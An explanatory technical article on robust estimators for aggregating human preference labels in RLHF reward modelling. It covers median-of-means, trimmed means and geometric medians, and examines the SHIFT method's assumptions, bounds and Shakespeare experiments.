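# Robust statistics for combining human feedback when only a few raters deviate

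## Reward models, raters and the basic robust estimators

Robust statistics deals with data in which some values come from a source other than the one under study. An average gives every value the same weight, so one extreme value can move the result by any amount. Robust methods, of which the median is the most familiar, limit how far a few values can move it. The modern subject dates from the work of John Tukey, Peter Huber and Frank Hampel in the 1960s.

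In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs from an AI language model, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts what people will prefer. Its scores then guide the language model's training. Researchers call the people who make the comparisons annotators, labelers, workers or voters; here they are all called raters. Raters disagree with one another, some are careless, and a few may be hostile. If the deviations are few, robust statistics offers ways to recover what the remaining data share, though much depends on what "few" refers to.

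### From pairwise labels to a reward model

Developers ask raters for comparisons mostly because comparing answers is easier than writing them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct answer that a person could write down, but most people can say which of two answers is better. So a rater reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks one, and that choice becomes the label.

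To turn labels into scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce picks. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden reward r, and

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding ten points to every reward changes no prediction, and comparisons alone cannot determine where the zero of the scale lies.

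Maximum likelihood fits the model by choosing the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. These rewards maximise the sum, over all labels, of log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of the response's features, so fitting the model is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. In a real system the features come from inside a language model (4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B), and developers usually train the whole network along with the weights.

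Suppose length is the only feature, and the two answers in every comparison differ in length by exactly one unit. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero shows that σ(weight) must equal the share of labels that favour the longer answer. If 62% of labels favour it, the weight is about 0.5. If all of them do, the likelihood keeps rising as the weight grows and has no finite maximum, so a single rater's estimate can be extremely large even if the rater labels honestly.

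The sum does not record which rater gave each label, so shuffling the raters' names across the dataset would leave the reward model unchanged. Liu and colleagues describe this as an implicit assumption that all raters share one preference mechanism, and warn that ignoring real differences can bias the reward estimates. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, fits the same Bradley–Terry likelihood and so makes the same assumption.

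When raters do differ, the pooled fit returns a blend. In the toy case, the blend is exactly the average of the raters' preference frequencies, weighted by the number of labels each rater gave, so a rater who gives ten times as many labels as another has ten times the influence.

### Contamination and breakdown

The standard way to describe partly bad data comes from Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992). Write P for the distribution one wants to learn and A for an arbitrary one. Under Huber contamination each data point comes from the mixture

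(1 − ε)P + εA,

so that a fraction ε of the data, on average, can be anything at all. Huber studied how to estimate the centre of a normal distribution under this kind of disturbance, and found that the most robust estimators, in a large-sample sense, are intermediates between the sample mean and the sample median.

In Huber's model, the bad points arrive independently of the good ones. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) uses a stronger model, in which an adversary inspects the clean sample and then replaces points of its choice with its own. For human feedback, Huber's model resembles a labelling pool that includes some bad workers, while the stronger model is closer to an attacker who can read the existing votes before deciding which ones to overwrite.

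The classical measure of an estimator's robustness is its breakdown point, the largest share of bad data it can withstand before its error can grow without limit. Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, trace it to Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis. They define it as the smallest share that lets the error grow without limit, which differs from the definition here by one data point. The mean has a breakdown point of zero because a single bad value can move it any distance, while the median can withstand any share below half. No sensible estimator does better than the median on this measure, because once most of the points are bad, the good ones look like the contamination.

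The breakdown point is informative only for sensible estimators, because a rule that ignores the data and always answers 7 never breaks down. Lecué and Lerasle distrust this classical measure because it doesn't guarantee accuracy, and they propose counting the outliers an estimator can absorb while its error stays below a stated rate. For preference data, Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023) note in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* that an attacker can't move a ranking infinitely far and can at most reverse it. They instead measure what share of the data an attacker must alter to shift the answer by a given amount. Medians can do badly on this measure. In one example with four items, altering less than 5% of the distribution flips more than half the item pairs in the median ranking (the ranking with the least average disagreement with the voters' rankings). The danger is greatest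 when opinion on the items is close to evenly split.

### One reward weight, nine raters

The weights in a fitted reward model can be arbitrarily large. Suppose nine raters have each labelled enough comparisons for a separate fit, and their weights on length are 0.48, 0.50, 0.51, 0.49, 0.52, 0.50, 0.47, 0.53 and 5.0. The first eight raters mildly prefer longer answers, while the ninth picks the longer answer almost every time.

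The mean of the nine numbers is 1.0, which matches no individual's value. At 1.0, people would choose the longer answer 73% of the time, but eight of the nine choose it about 62% of the time.

The median, the middle value once the numbers are in order, is 0.50.

The trimmed mean discards the k smallest and k largest values and averages the rest. With k = 1, it drops 0.47 and 5.0, and the other seven values average 0.504. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, observe that the estimator moves from the ordinary mean at k = 0 to the median as k increases to its largest permitted value (four, for nine raters).

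Median-of-means splits the data into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the block averages. Three consecutive blocks of three raters have averages of 0.497, 0.503 and 2.0. The outlier distorts only its own block's average, and the median of the three is 0.503.

| Estimator | Result | Bad raters it withstands in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 0.504 | 1 |
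| Median-of-means, three blocks | 0.503 | 1 |
| Median | 0.50 | 4 |

Adding a second bad rater shows where the right-hand column comes from. If the first rater also reports 5.0 instead of 0.48, two of the three blocks average about 2.0, so the median-of-means estimate is 2.0. If the two bad raters report 5,000 instead, it rises to about 1,667. If both bad raters were in the same block, the estimate would still be 0.503, but a worst-case guarantee must hold however the bad raters are placed. The trimmed mean also fails when two raters report 5.0, because cutting one value from the top leaves the other 5.0 in place, and the result is 1.15.

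The median tolerates far more bad raters. Replacing the three lowest honest values with 5.0 makes four of the nine raters bad, but moves the median only from 0.50 to 0.53. Four bad raters cannot push it higher, because the fifth-lowest value is then the largest of the five remaining honest values. With a fifth bad rater, the median jumps to 5.0.

In median-of-means, one bad point can ruin at most one block, so b bad points ruin at most b blocks. As long as b is smaller than K/2, where K is the number of blocks, more than half the block averages are clean, and the median of all K averages lies within the range of the clean ones. *K-bMOM* (Brunet-Saumard, Genetay and Saumard, 2020) compares this limit with that of the ordinary median. When n and K are odd, the median of n points withstands (n − 1)/2 bad ones, while median-of-means withstands (K − 1)/2, regardless of block size. The paper also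 shows that drawing many overlapping blocks at random, with replacement, somewhat raises the share of bad points the method can tolerate. For blocks of three, that share approaches 20.6%, against about 16.7% with separate blocks.

Trimming has a comparable rule. If there are no more hostile values than the number cut from each end, any hostile values that remain must lie between the honest extremes. This is because a hostile value larger than every honest one would be among the values cut from the top, and likewise at the bottom. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026), which deals with networks of computers some of which may send arbitrary numbers, uses this argument in a form that suits human raters well, because it allows each honest source to have its own fixed offset from the common value. However, the error bound contains the largest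 such offset, and gathering more data from the same sources does not shrink that offset.

Despite its robustness, the median is not always the best choice, because it measures a different quantity from the mean. The two generally agree only when the honest values are spread symmetrically. Suppose six raters put a weight of 0.2 on length and four put 0.9. The mean is 0.48, but the median is 0.2. None of these raters is an outlier, yet the four who chose 0.9 have no effect on the median. Median-of-means and the trimmed mean are designed to keep some of the median's protection while still estimating the mean.

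The ninth rater in the example may be the most consistent of the group rather than malicious. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension of Bradley–Terry in which each rater has a reliability β, and the probability of a pick becomes σ(β(r(A) − r(B))). A rater with β = 10 who shares everyone else's weight of 0.5 would produce a fitted weight of 5.0. A robust estimator gives the same answer whichever explanation is true, which is convenient but also a fair objection to using one without looking at who the outliers are.

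### What median-of-means guarantees

The arithmetic above says nothing about how close the estimate comes to the truth when the honest values are themselves noisy. For that there is a standard theorem, which Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, prove in half a page. Take n independent draws from one distribution with mean μ and variance σ² (here σ is a standard deviation, not the logistic function). Pick a failure probability δ that one is willing to accept, and use k = ⌈8 log(1/δ)⌉ equal blocks, where log is the natural logarithm and the brackets mean rounding up. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

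|estimate − μ| ≤ σ √(32 log(1/δ) / n).

Each block holds m = n/k values, so its average has standard deviation σ/√m. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with finite variance, the average is within 2σ/√m of μ with probability at least 3/4. The median of the block averages can be further than that from μ only if at least half of the block averages are. Each one is that far off with probability at most 1/4. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far a count of independent events strays from its expected value, and it implies that the probability of k/2 or more block averages being that far off is at most e^(−k/8). Substituting the chosen k gives the formula.

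For comparison, if we know only that the variance is finite, the best general bound for the plain mean is σ/√(nδ). At a failure probability δ of one in a million, the median-of-means bound is about 21σ/√n and the bound for the mean is 1,000σ/√n. At 5%, the mean has the smaller bound, 4.5σ/√n against 9.8σ/√n. The two bounds are equal near δ = 0.6%. So median-of-means has an advantage even on clean data, but only against rare, large errors. When the data are known to be Gaussian, the plain mean is optimal.

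Lugosi and Mendelson also reproduce a lower bound showing that, for any estimator, there is a distribution with variance σ² for which the error exceeds σ √(log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least δ. The error bound for median-of-means is within a factor of about 5.7 of this, which leaves little room for a better method.

The theorem guarantees very little for nine raters. With three blocks, the failure probability is at most e^(−3/8), or about 69%. Reaching 95% confidence takes 24 blocks, and therefore dozens of raters at least. The small example is meant to show how the estimators work.

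The results so far assume clean data. With b bad points among n, the number of blocks K has to exceed 2b, so the blocks shrink as contamination grows. Laforgue, Staerman and Clémençon (2020), in *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers*, explain that the final accuracy is roughly that of one clean block. A block holds n/K points, so the error is of order σ√(K/n), or σ√(b/n) when K is close to 2b. If the bad points are a constant share of the data, collecting more data does not help, because the blocks never get bigger. Their bounds cover any share of bad points ε below one half, but with a constant that grows like 1/(1 − 2ε)^(3/2). That factor is 1.4 when a tenth of the data is bad and 11 when four tenths are.

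De Juan and Mazuelas turn this into a sharper statement for the adversary who sees the data first. With an adversarial share α of at most 0.4 and a suitable number of blocks, the error is at most a constant times

σ (√(log(2/δ)/n) + √α),

and no estimator can improve on the order of this bound if finite variance is the only assumption. The first term shrinks as data accumulate and the second does not. They meet when n is about log(2/δ)/α. With 1% of raters hostile and δ at 5%, that is around 370 raters, after which recruiting more brings little further gain. The floor is also proportional to σ, which for human feedback includes honest disagreement. An attacker can do more damage in a pool of raters with widely scattered views than in a pool that nearly agrees, because there is more room to hide among the honest values.

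The floor is lower when the honest values have light tails. The trimmed mean's floor is then of order α√(log(1/α)), and that of median-of-means is only α^(2/3). At α = 1%, these are roughly 0.02 and 0.05 in units of σ, ignoring constants. For certain symmetric distributions, including Gaussians, median-of-means reaches order α, or 0.01, and beats the trimmed mean. Neither estimator is always better, so it seems reasonable to trim when the honest estimates have light tails and to use block medians when they look symmetric.

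A practical weakness of both methods is that someone has to guess how much of the data is bad. For the trimmed mean, Oliveira and colleagues cut ⌊εn⌋ + ⌈log(4/δ)⌉ values from each end, which is 55 per end for 1,000 raters, 5% contamination and 95% confidence. They say it is unclear whether ε really needs to be known. Laforgue and colleagues note that overestimating the bad share still gives a valid bound, though a looser one. Underestimating it is more dangerous, and hostile raters have an incentive to encourage that mistake.

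### Reward weights in several dimensions

A reward model has many weights, and there is no single natural way to order vectors and pick the middle one. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each weight separately. The geometric median is the point whose summed distance to all the data points is smallest:

geometric median = the m that minimises Σ ‖xᵢ − m‖.

*The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) traces the geometric median back to Fermat, Torricelli and Weber. This median is robust because it minimises the sum of plain distances to the data points, whereas minimising the sum of *squared* distances gives the ordinary mean. *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (2013) relies on a lemma showing that any point far from the geometric median is also far from a constant fraction of the data. So if most of the data are near the true centre,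 the geometric median cannot be far from it.

Either the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median can replace the one-dimensional median in median-of-means. Lugosi and Mendelson show that coordinate-wise medians of block averages give an error bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of dimensions. The geometric median avoids that dependence and is efficient to compute because it minimises a convex function. In high dimensions, however, it is less accurate than the best possible estimators, and those known to reach the best accuracy are considerably harder to compute.

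When combining human feedback, the choice between the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median affects more than accuracy. Suppose three raters have the reward weight vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so each cares about exactly one thing. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), because two of the three raters put zero on every weight. The geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), by symmetry. Which is better depends on what one believes about how raters deviate, and that can't be determined from the vectors alone. If the raters share a centre of (0, 0, 0) and each has one personal quirk, the coordinate-wise median recovers the centre exactly, while the geometric median mixes the quirks into its estimate. But if all three views are legitimate and the goal is a compromise, the coordinate-wise median discards everything the raters care about.

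### Three meanings of "few deviate"

Papers on robust feedback nearly all assume that deviations are sparse, and they mean at least three different things by it.

**Few entries per rater.** Every rater may differ from the centre, but only on a few entries, where an entry is one coordinate of what is estimated for that rater. *Collaborative Learning of Discrete Distributions under Heterogeneity and Communication Constraints* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the SHIFT method, formalises this as sparse heterogeneity: each source differs from a central distribution on at most s of d entries, with s much smaller than d. For example, suppose there are 100 raters and 50 reward weights, and each rater differs from the centre on two weights. The 200 deviations average four per weight, so about 96 raters agree on a typical weight, and a coordinate-wise median handles this easily.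 A method that looks for bad raters would have to reject everyone, because no rater matches the centre on every weight. Unlike the other kinds of sparsity, this one also makes it possible to estimate each rater's own departures from the centre once the centre is known, so the deviations become information about people. The calculation above doesn't hold if the deviations concentrate on the same few weights, as they might on a politically divisive question.

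When only a few raters deviate, most raters are sound and a minority may be wrong about everything, on purpose or otherwise. The natural approach is to fit an estimate for each rater and take a median or trimmed mean across raters, which caps each person's influence no matter how many labels they submit. This requires knowing who gave which label, and the sound raters must be a majority, preferably a large one. The result estimates the centre of that majority and gives no useful information about the others. Strategic raters, who misreport their real preferences to pull the result their way, fit this description only while they are a minority, and all raters could be strategic at once.

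**Few wrong labels.** Raters are broadly reliable, but a small share of individual comparisons is wrong because the rater misclicked or misread the prompt. Without knowing who gave each label, an estimator can attach a correction term to every label and penalise the corrections so that nearly all of them stay at zero, which treats wrong labels as outliers. Because a label has only two possible values, a wrong one never stands out as an extreme value and can be detected only when it contradicts a confident prediction. If the reward model gives response A a 99% chance of being preferred and the label favours B, something is probably wrong. If the model gives A 62%, a flipped label is indistinguishable from an ordinary difference of taste.

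Whether deviations are sparse depends on whether we count raters or labels. Suppose nine raters give 100 labels each, and one rater is hostile. Only one rater in nine is bad, and the median across raters tolerates up to four. But 100 of the 900 labels are bad. Someone who shuffled the labels and applied median-of-means without tracking who gave them would need more than 200 blocks, which leaves about four labels per block and very little accuracy. Now suppose all nine raters are honest but make five mistakes each. Only 45 of the 900 labels (5%) are wrong, but no rater is free of errors, which violates the assumptions of a method that relies on a clean majority of raters. The method may still do well, since each rater's estimate is only slightly off, but its assumptions do not guarantee this.

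## A median across raters who differ on a few entries (SHIFT)

Under sparse heterogeneity, where each rater departs from the centre on only a few entries, most entries still have many raters who agree on them. Huang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2022) used this observation to build SHIFT, short for "sparse heterogeneity inspired collaboration and fine-tuning". It estimates the centre with a median across sources (here, raters), then restores each source's own values for the entries where it really differs.

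The SHIFT paper uses data from simulated groups of users and Shakespeare's plays, not preference data, and much of it concerns users who can each send only a few bits to a central server. Applying SHIFT to raters therefore means extrapolating from a related problem, and the method loses part of its advantage in the new setting.

### What the entries would be for raters

There are T sources, and each supplies n independent observations. An observation is one of d possible outcomes, so source t has a list of d probabilities, pᵗ, and the centre has its own list, p*. Huang and colleagues write sparse heterogeneity as

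‖pᵗ − p*‖₀ ≤ s for every t,

where ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero. Their motivating example is vocabulary. Most words are about equally common in tragedies and comedies, but "sorrowful" turns up more in tragedies and "convivial" more in comedies. The assumption puts no limit on the size of a deviation.

The closest match in human feedback is a rater who sorts responses into a fixed list of labels. Each entry is then the share of responses that the rater gives a certain label. These shares sum to 1, so a rater can't deviate on exactly one entry. For example, a rater who uses the harassment label more often must use another label less often. The raters also need a comparable mix of responses, or differences in the responses they see will look like differences in judgement.

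Raters seem to differ in how often they use each label. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of how well language models can imitate individual raters, includes a crude comparison of two guessing rules. Always guessing a rater's own most common label was right 50.2% of the time for harmlessness and 46.4% for helpfulness, while always guessing the most common label overall was right 45.1% and 34.3% of the time. These figures don't show whether raters differ on only a few labels.

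Pairwise comparisons also fit the model. Suppose developers define 50 types of comparison, such as a cautious answer against a direct one, and each time give the rater a new comparison of a random type. An outcome is a type and the side the rater picks, so d = 100. A rater who picks the cautious answer 70% of the time has entries of 0.7/50 = 0.014 and 0.3/50 = 0.006 for that type. If each rater differs from the centre on at most two types, s = 4. The examples below use this setting with 50 raters.

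SHIFT requires a record of which rater gave each label. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), an analysis of methods that learn individual preferences, represents the original data as one labelled set per rater. Common practice is to merge these sets by majority vote or by combining rankings. SHIFT can't run on the merged data if the raters' identities have been discarded.

### The two stages

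In the first stage, SHIFT takes each entry separately and computes the median of the raters' estimates, or their trimmed mean. In the second stage it goes back to each rater and compares the rater's own estimate with the centre. The rater receives the centre's value if

|centre − own| ≤ √(α · own / n),

and otherwise keeps the original estimate. A small frequency measured from n observations has a standard deviation of about √(own/n), so √α is the number of standard deviations that SHIFT puts down to chance. Huang and colleagues let α grow like ln n.

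In this example with invented numbers, one rater has 1,000 labels and α = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. The developers receive every label in full.

| Label | Centre | Rater's own share | Largest gap put down to chance | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No problem | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.065 | 0.60 |
| Harassment | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.05 |
| Bad advice | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.037 | 0.20 |
| False claim | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
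| Other | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.017 | 0.05 |

The rater uses "harassment" much less than the centre and "bad advice" much more. SHIFT keeps these two differences and treats the other three as noise. The final shares happen to sum to 1, but SHIFT doesn't guarantee this because it adjusts each entry separately. It doesn't require s as an input, and both stages use the same data.

If the rule is applied to full labels, a rater who has never used a label has a share of zero for that label. The allowed gap is then also zero, so the rule can never replace the rater's share with the centre's. This hardly arises in the paper's setting, because coincidental matches (explained below) keep the estimates away from zero. Putting the centre's share under the square root instead of the rater's own, as the paper's prose does at one point, avoids the problem.

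The entry-wise median is more robust than the geometric median to raters' personal quirks, and its advantage grows with the number of entries. Statisticians call isolated bad entries cellwise outliers. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2023) shows that if 5% of cells are bad, independently of one another, then with 15 columns more than half of the rows contain at least one bad cell. The entry-wise median still works as long as fewer than half the values in each column are bad. The geometric median can fail when the bad share per column is only about 1/d, which would be 1% in the running example. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw simulated 100 points around zero in four dimensions and replaced a growing share of cells with the value 500, spreading the replacements over as many points as possible. When 25% of each column had been replaced, every point had one bad cell and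 the geometric median was 250 from the origin.

An adversary who can change a fixed number of values can spread the changes so that most samples contain a corrupted value, while the number of corrupted values in each coordinate stays bounded. *On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption* (2020) studies this kind of adversary.

The entry-wise median is better suited to raters who each deviate on a few entries than to a pool where a few raters are wrong about everything. According to *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015), it can tolerate on the order of √n outliers among n points before its accuracy falls below the clean-data rate. Tukey's median, which picks the point deepest inside the cloud of data, can tolerate on the order of √(pn) in p dimensions, or about ten times as many when p is 100.

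The paper's message limit adds one more step. Each user may send only b bits, which allows 2^b different messages, so each user applies a random hash function that maps the d outcomes to 2^b symbols and sends the resulting symbol. The server knows every user's hash function. For outcome k, it counts the messages that equal the symbol k would have produced. A message matches if the outcome really was k, or by coincidence, so the probability of a match is

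m_k = p_k + (1 − p_k)/2^b.

Solving for p_k corrects for coincidental matches on average, but they still add noise. With 2-bit messages, an outcome of probability 1/300 matches about 25% of messages, nearly all by coincidence. From 100,000 observations, the recovered probability has a standard deviation of about 0.0018, ten times what full labels would give. Messages this short make each source's own data poor, so borrowing from other sources helps a lot.

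### Why few entries are unsafe

The proof rests on a counting argument. Call an entry unsafe if a share η or more of the sources deviate there. T sources with at most s deviations each have at most sT deviations between them, and every unsafe entry uses up at least ηT of these. The number of unsafe entries is therefore at most

sT / (ηT) = s/η.

In the running example, 50 raters with s = 4 have at most 200 deviations in total. With η = 0.2, an entry can be unsafe only if at least ten raters deviate on it, so at most 20 of the 100 entries can be unsafe. This bound doesn't depend on the number of raters or entries, so it would still be 20 with 10,000 entries.

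On a safe entry the median does well. At most nine of the 50 raters deviate there, and if all nine deviate upwards, however far, they push the median up by only about 0.3 standard deviations of one honest rater's estimate. Huang and colleagues prove a general version. If a share β of the sources deviate on entry k, the expected squared error of the median there is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

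β²v/n + v/(Tn) + 1/n²,

where v = m_k(1 − m_k) is the variance of a single match. The first term comes from the push, and the second is the ordinary sampling noise of T sources together. The last one reflects skew: the median of a set of frequencies sits slightly away from their mean, and recruiting more sources doesn't correct this. They prove the result for η up to 1/5 and remark that any constant below one half would work.

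The median may be badly wrong on an unsafe entry, but the second stage replaces a rater's own estimate with the centre's value only when the two are within the allowed gap, so a wrong centre can add an error of at most that gap. Each rater's final estimate is therefore about as accurate as one person's data allows on the unsafe entries and the entries where that rater deviates, which total at most 24 in the example. On the other 76 or more, it is nearly as accurate as the whole pool's data allows.

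### The upper and lower bounds

Adding up the errors over all entries gives the main theorem for the median version. Up to logarithmic factors, the expected squared error for any one source is at most of order

max(2^b, s) / (2^b n) + d / (2^b T n).

The theorem requires n ≥ 2^(b+6) ln n observations per source, and n must also be large enough to make a leftover term of d/n² negligible. A source that relies on its own data has an error of order d/(2^b n). Pooling everything as if all sources were alike gives the small second term, plus the squared distance between the source's distribution and the average distribution, which more data never removes. Compared with working alone, SHIFT reduces the number of observations needed by a factor of about

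min{T, d / max(s, 2^b)}.

With 300 outcomes, 30 sources, s = 5 and 2-bit messages, the factor is 30.

Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no method can improve on the median version in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors, even if each user's message can depend on earlier ones. They consider two extreme cases. When all sources are identical, the problem is to learn one distribution from Tn observations, and earlier results give the second term. The first term comes from a case where each source puts all its probability on at most s/2 outcomes. The source of interest shares no outcomes with the others, so their data are useless for learning about it. The assumption still holds because the centre also has at most s/2 nonzero entries, so each source differs from it on at most s entries.

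The sparsity assumption limits only the number of deviating entries. Those entries can carry all of the probability, as in the second case, so raters with sparse differences are not necessarily nearly the same.

The optimality result covers only the median. If SHIFT instead trims a share ω of the values from each end, its bound contains a term dω²/(2^b n), which does not shrink as more sources join. At 10% trimming, this term limits the guaranteed gain over working alone to a factor of about 100. Trimming less raises this limit, but it also raises s/ω, the number of entries that the proof has to treat as unsafe.

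### Twenty-six raters who deviate together

All these guarantees apply to each source separately. A developer who wants a single reward model for everyone needs an accurate estimate of the centre, which the main theorem does not guarantee.

Suppose a rater at the centre would pick the cautious answer 70% of the time, but 26 of the 50 raters pick it only 20% of the time. The same 26 also differ from the centre in the same way on one other type of comparison. Each of them then differs from the centre on four entries out of 100, so the assumption holds with s = 4. Together they account for 104 of the 200 deviations it allows. But they are a majority on those four entries, so the median there is close to their value. The entry for choosing the cautious answer is 0.014 at the centre and 0.004 for the 26, and the median is close to 0.004.

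The median moves abruptly once half the raters deviate. If 20 of 50 raters deviate downwards, it falls by about one standard deviation of an honest rater's estimate, and 24 can lower it by a little under two. With 25, it lands halfway between the two groups, and with 26 it moves all the way to the deviating group.

The other 24 raters may be unaffected. With about 1,000 labels each, the gap between 0.014 and 0.004 exceeds the threshold (taking full labels and α = ln n), so SHIFT tends to keep their own values. With 500 labels each, the threshold rises to about 0.013, so SHIFT would usually replace a minority rater's 0.014 with the majority's 0.004. This error is within the theorem's bound for 500 labels, but it should still concern a developer who wants to preserve minority views.

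The data don't show which group is deviating. One could equally call the 26 raters' distribution the centre, in which case the other 24 deviate on four entries each. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Optimal Multitask Linear Regression and Contextual Bandits under Sparse Heterogeneity*, which extends the idea to regression, that the shared parameter "may not be identifiable". Their results for individual tasks hold for every choice of centre that satisfies the assumption. The labels alone can't show whether the 26 raters misread the instructions, in which case the median has failed, or hold the majority opinion, in which case it has done what a majority rule should.

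The counting argument limits how far such a takeover can spread. Taking over an entry requires 26 raters, so 200 deviations are enough for at most seven entries, and the median still follows the centre on at least 93 of the 100. This limit is less reassuring if those seven are the entries people argue about.

Huang and colleagues do have a result for the centre itself, Corollary 3.4, and it needs an extra condition. The deviations must spread out so that each entry has on the order of sT/d deviating sources, which is two raters per entry in the example. The squared error of the whole centre is then, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

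s² / (d · 2^b n) + d / (2^b T n) + d/n².

If twenty-six raters deviate on one entry, that is thirteen times as many as an even spread would put there. Differences in vocabulary may be scattered as the corollary requires, since each play has its own subject, but disagreements over divisive questions may cluster on the same entries, where the corollary gives no protection.

### When every label arrives in full

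In ordinary labelling, developers don't limit raters to a few bits. They store the whole answer, which takes seven bits when there are 100 possible outcomes. This makes 2^b at least d, so the factor min{T, d/max(s, 2^b)} is at most 1 and there is no guaranteed gain in squared error.

*Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016) contains the calculation that explains this. With full labels, the expected squared error of one source's observed frequencies, summed over all outcomes, is

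(1 − Σ p_k²) / n,

which is at most (1 − 1/d)/n. The error is always below 1/n, whether there are ten outcomes or ten million. Under a tight message limit, a source working alone pays a penalty proportional to d, and collaboration removes most of it. With full labels there is no such penalty to remove.

This describes the worst case, in which a rater's unusual entries carry most of the probability. The appendix of the SHIFT paper gives a finer bound whose first term depends on how much probability the unsafe and personal entries carry. If those entries carry little, sharing can still reduce the squared error.

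The gain is more dependable in l1 error, the sum of the absolute errors. An error of 0.01 on each of 100 entries adds up to 1 in l1 error but only 0.01 in squared error, so l1 error gives much more weight to many small mistakes. It is probably the better measure for a developer who cares about rare but serious labels. For a single source with full labels, it scales as √(d/n), where d is the number of outcomes and n is the number of labels. With 1,000 labels spread evenly over 100 outcomes, it is about 0.25. The choice of measure also matters in related problems. *Refinement Methods for Distributed Distribution Estimation Under ℓᵖ-Losses*, on learning distributions from short messages, finds that the best possible rates change form exactly at squared error.

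For SHIFT with 2^b close to d, the appendix gives an l1 error of order

√(s/n) + √(d/(Tn)) + d/n,

again up to logarithmic factors. When n is large enough for the last term to be small, the improvement over working alone is about √min{T, d/s}. In the running example that is a factor of 5, equivalent to having 25 times as many labels. The constants eat into this. The proof allows up to 24 entries on which a rater gets no help, and if all outcomes are equally likely, those entries alone account for 24% of the error of working alone. The improvement would then be less than fourfold.

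### Simulations and Shakespeare

Huang and colleagues first tested SHIFT on simulated sources with d = 300 outcomes and 2-bit messages. The centre was the uniform distribution. They created each source by replacing s randomly chosen entries of the centre with random values, rescaled to keep the sum of those entries unchanged. The main settings used 30 sources, s = 5 and up to 100,000 observations per source. They compared SHIFT with a standard estimator, applied either to each source alone or to all the data pooled.

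SHIFT had the lowest error in most settings, and its error fell as more sources were added. Adding observations or sources did not remove the pooled estimate's bias. SHIFT lost its advantage as s approached 300, as expected when the sources share no centre. Results were similar when the centre's probabilities declined geometrically instead of being uniform.

These simulations favor the median because the deviations fall at random. An average entry in the main settings has 30 × 5/300 = 0.5 deviating sources. This random placement is close to the even spread in Corollary 3.4 and nearly the opposite of what a bloc of raters who agree with one another would produce.

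The results depended heavily on the threshold. Huang and colleagues used α = ln n, which is 11.5 for 100,000 observations, while the detailed version of their theorem requires at least 619. For the guarantee to hold, the allowed gap would have to be about seven times as wide as the one that worked well in practice. They also tried values from 1/32 of ln n to 16 times ln n. At one eighth of ln n and below, sources kept their own estimates on more than half of the entries, and SHIFT did no better than the baselines. The trimming share mattered much less. They advise choosing α so that sources keep their own estimates on only a few entries. This is sensible if deviations are sparse, but a developer who follows it will find few deviations whether or not the raters agree.

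For the test on real text, Huang and colleagues used 35 Shakespeare plays as sources. The outcomes were sequences of two letters (d = 676) or three letters (d = 17,576). They drew 20,000 sequences from each play and treated the frequencies in the full play as the truth. The table gives their average squared errors, multiplied by 100,000.

| Letters | Bits per message | Each play alone | Plain pooling | SHIFT, median | SHIFT, trimmed mean |
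|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 640 | 33 | 47 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 142 | 17 | 21 | 19 |
| 2 | 6 | 40 | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| 2 | 8 | 14 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 15,000 | 4,400 | 7,300 | 5,100 |
| 3 | 4 | 3,000 | 100 | 180 | 140 |
| 3 | 6 | 720 | 38 | 53 | 43 |
| 3 | 8 | 180 | 23 | 20 | 18 |

SHIFT beat the separate estimates in every row, often by a factor of ten or more. Plain pooling, which ignores the differences between plays, was best in five of the eight rows. With short messages, the noise is so large that the pooled estimate's bias hardly matters, and the mean uses the data more efficiently than the median. SHIFT beats pooling only when the messages are long enough for the bias to matter. The trimmed mean beat the median in all eight rows, although the optimality theorem covers only the median.

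With full labels, each play's own frequencies from 20,000 sequences would have a squared error of at most 1/20,000 by the formula above, or 5 in the table's units. That is half of SHIFT's lowest error for two letters and less than a third of its lowest for three. So the large gains in the table come from the message limit, which human feedback doesn't have.

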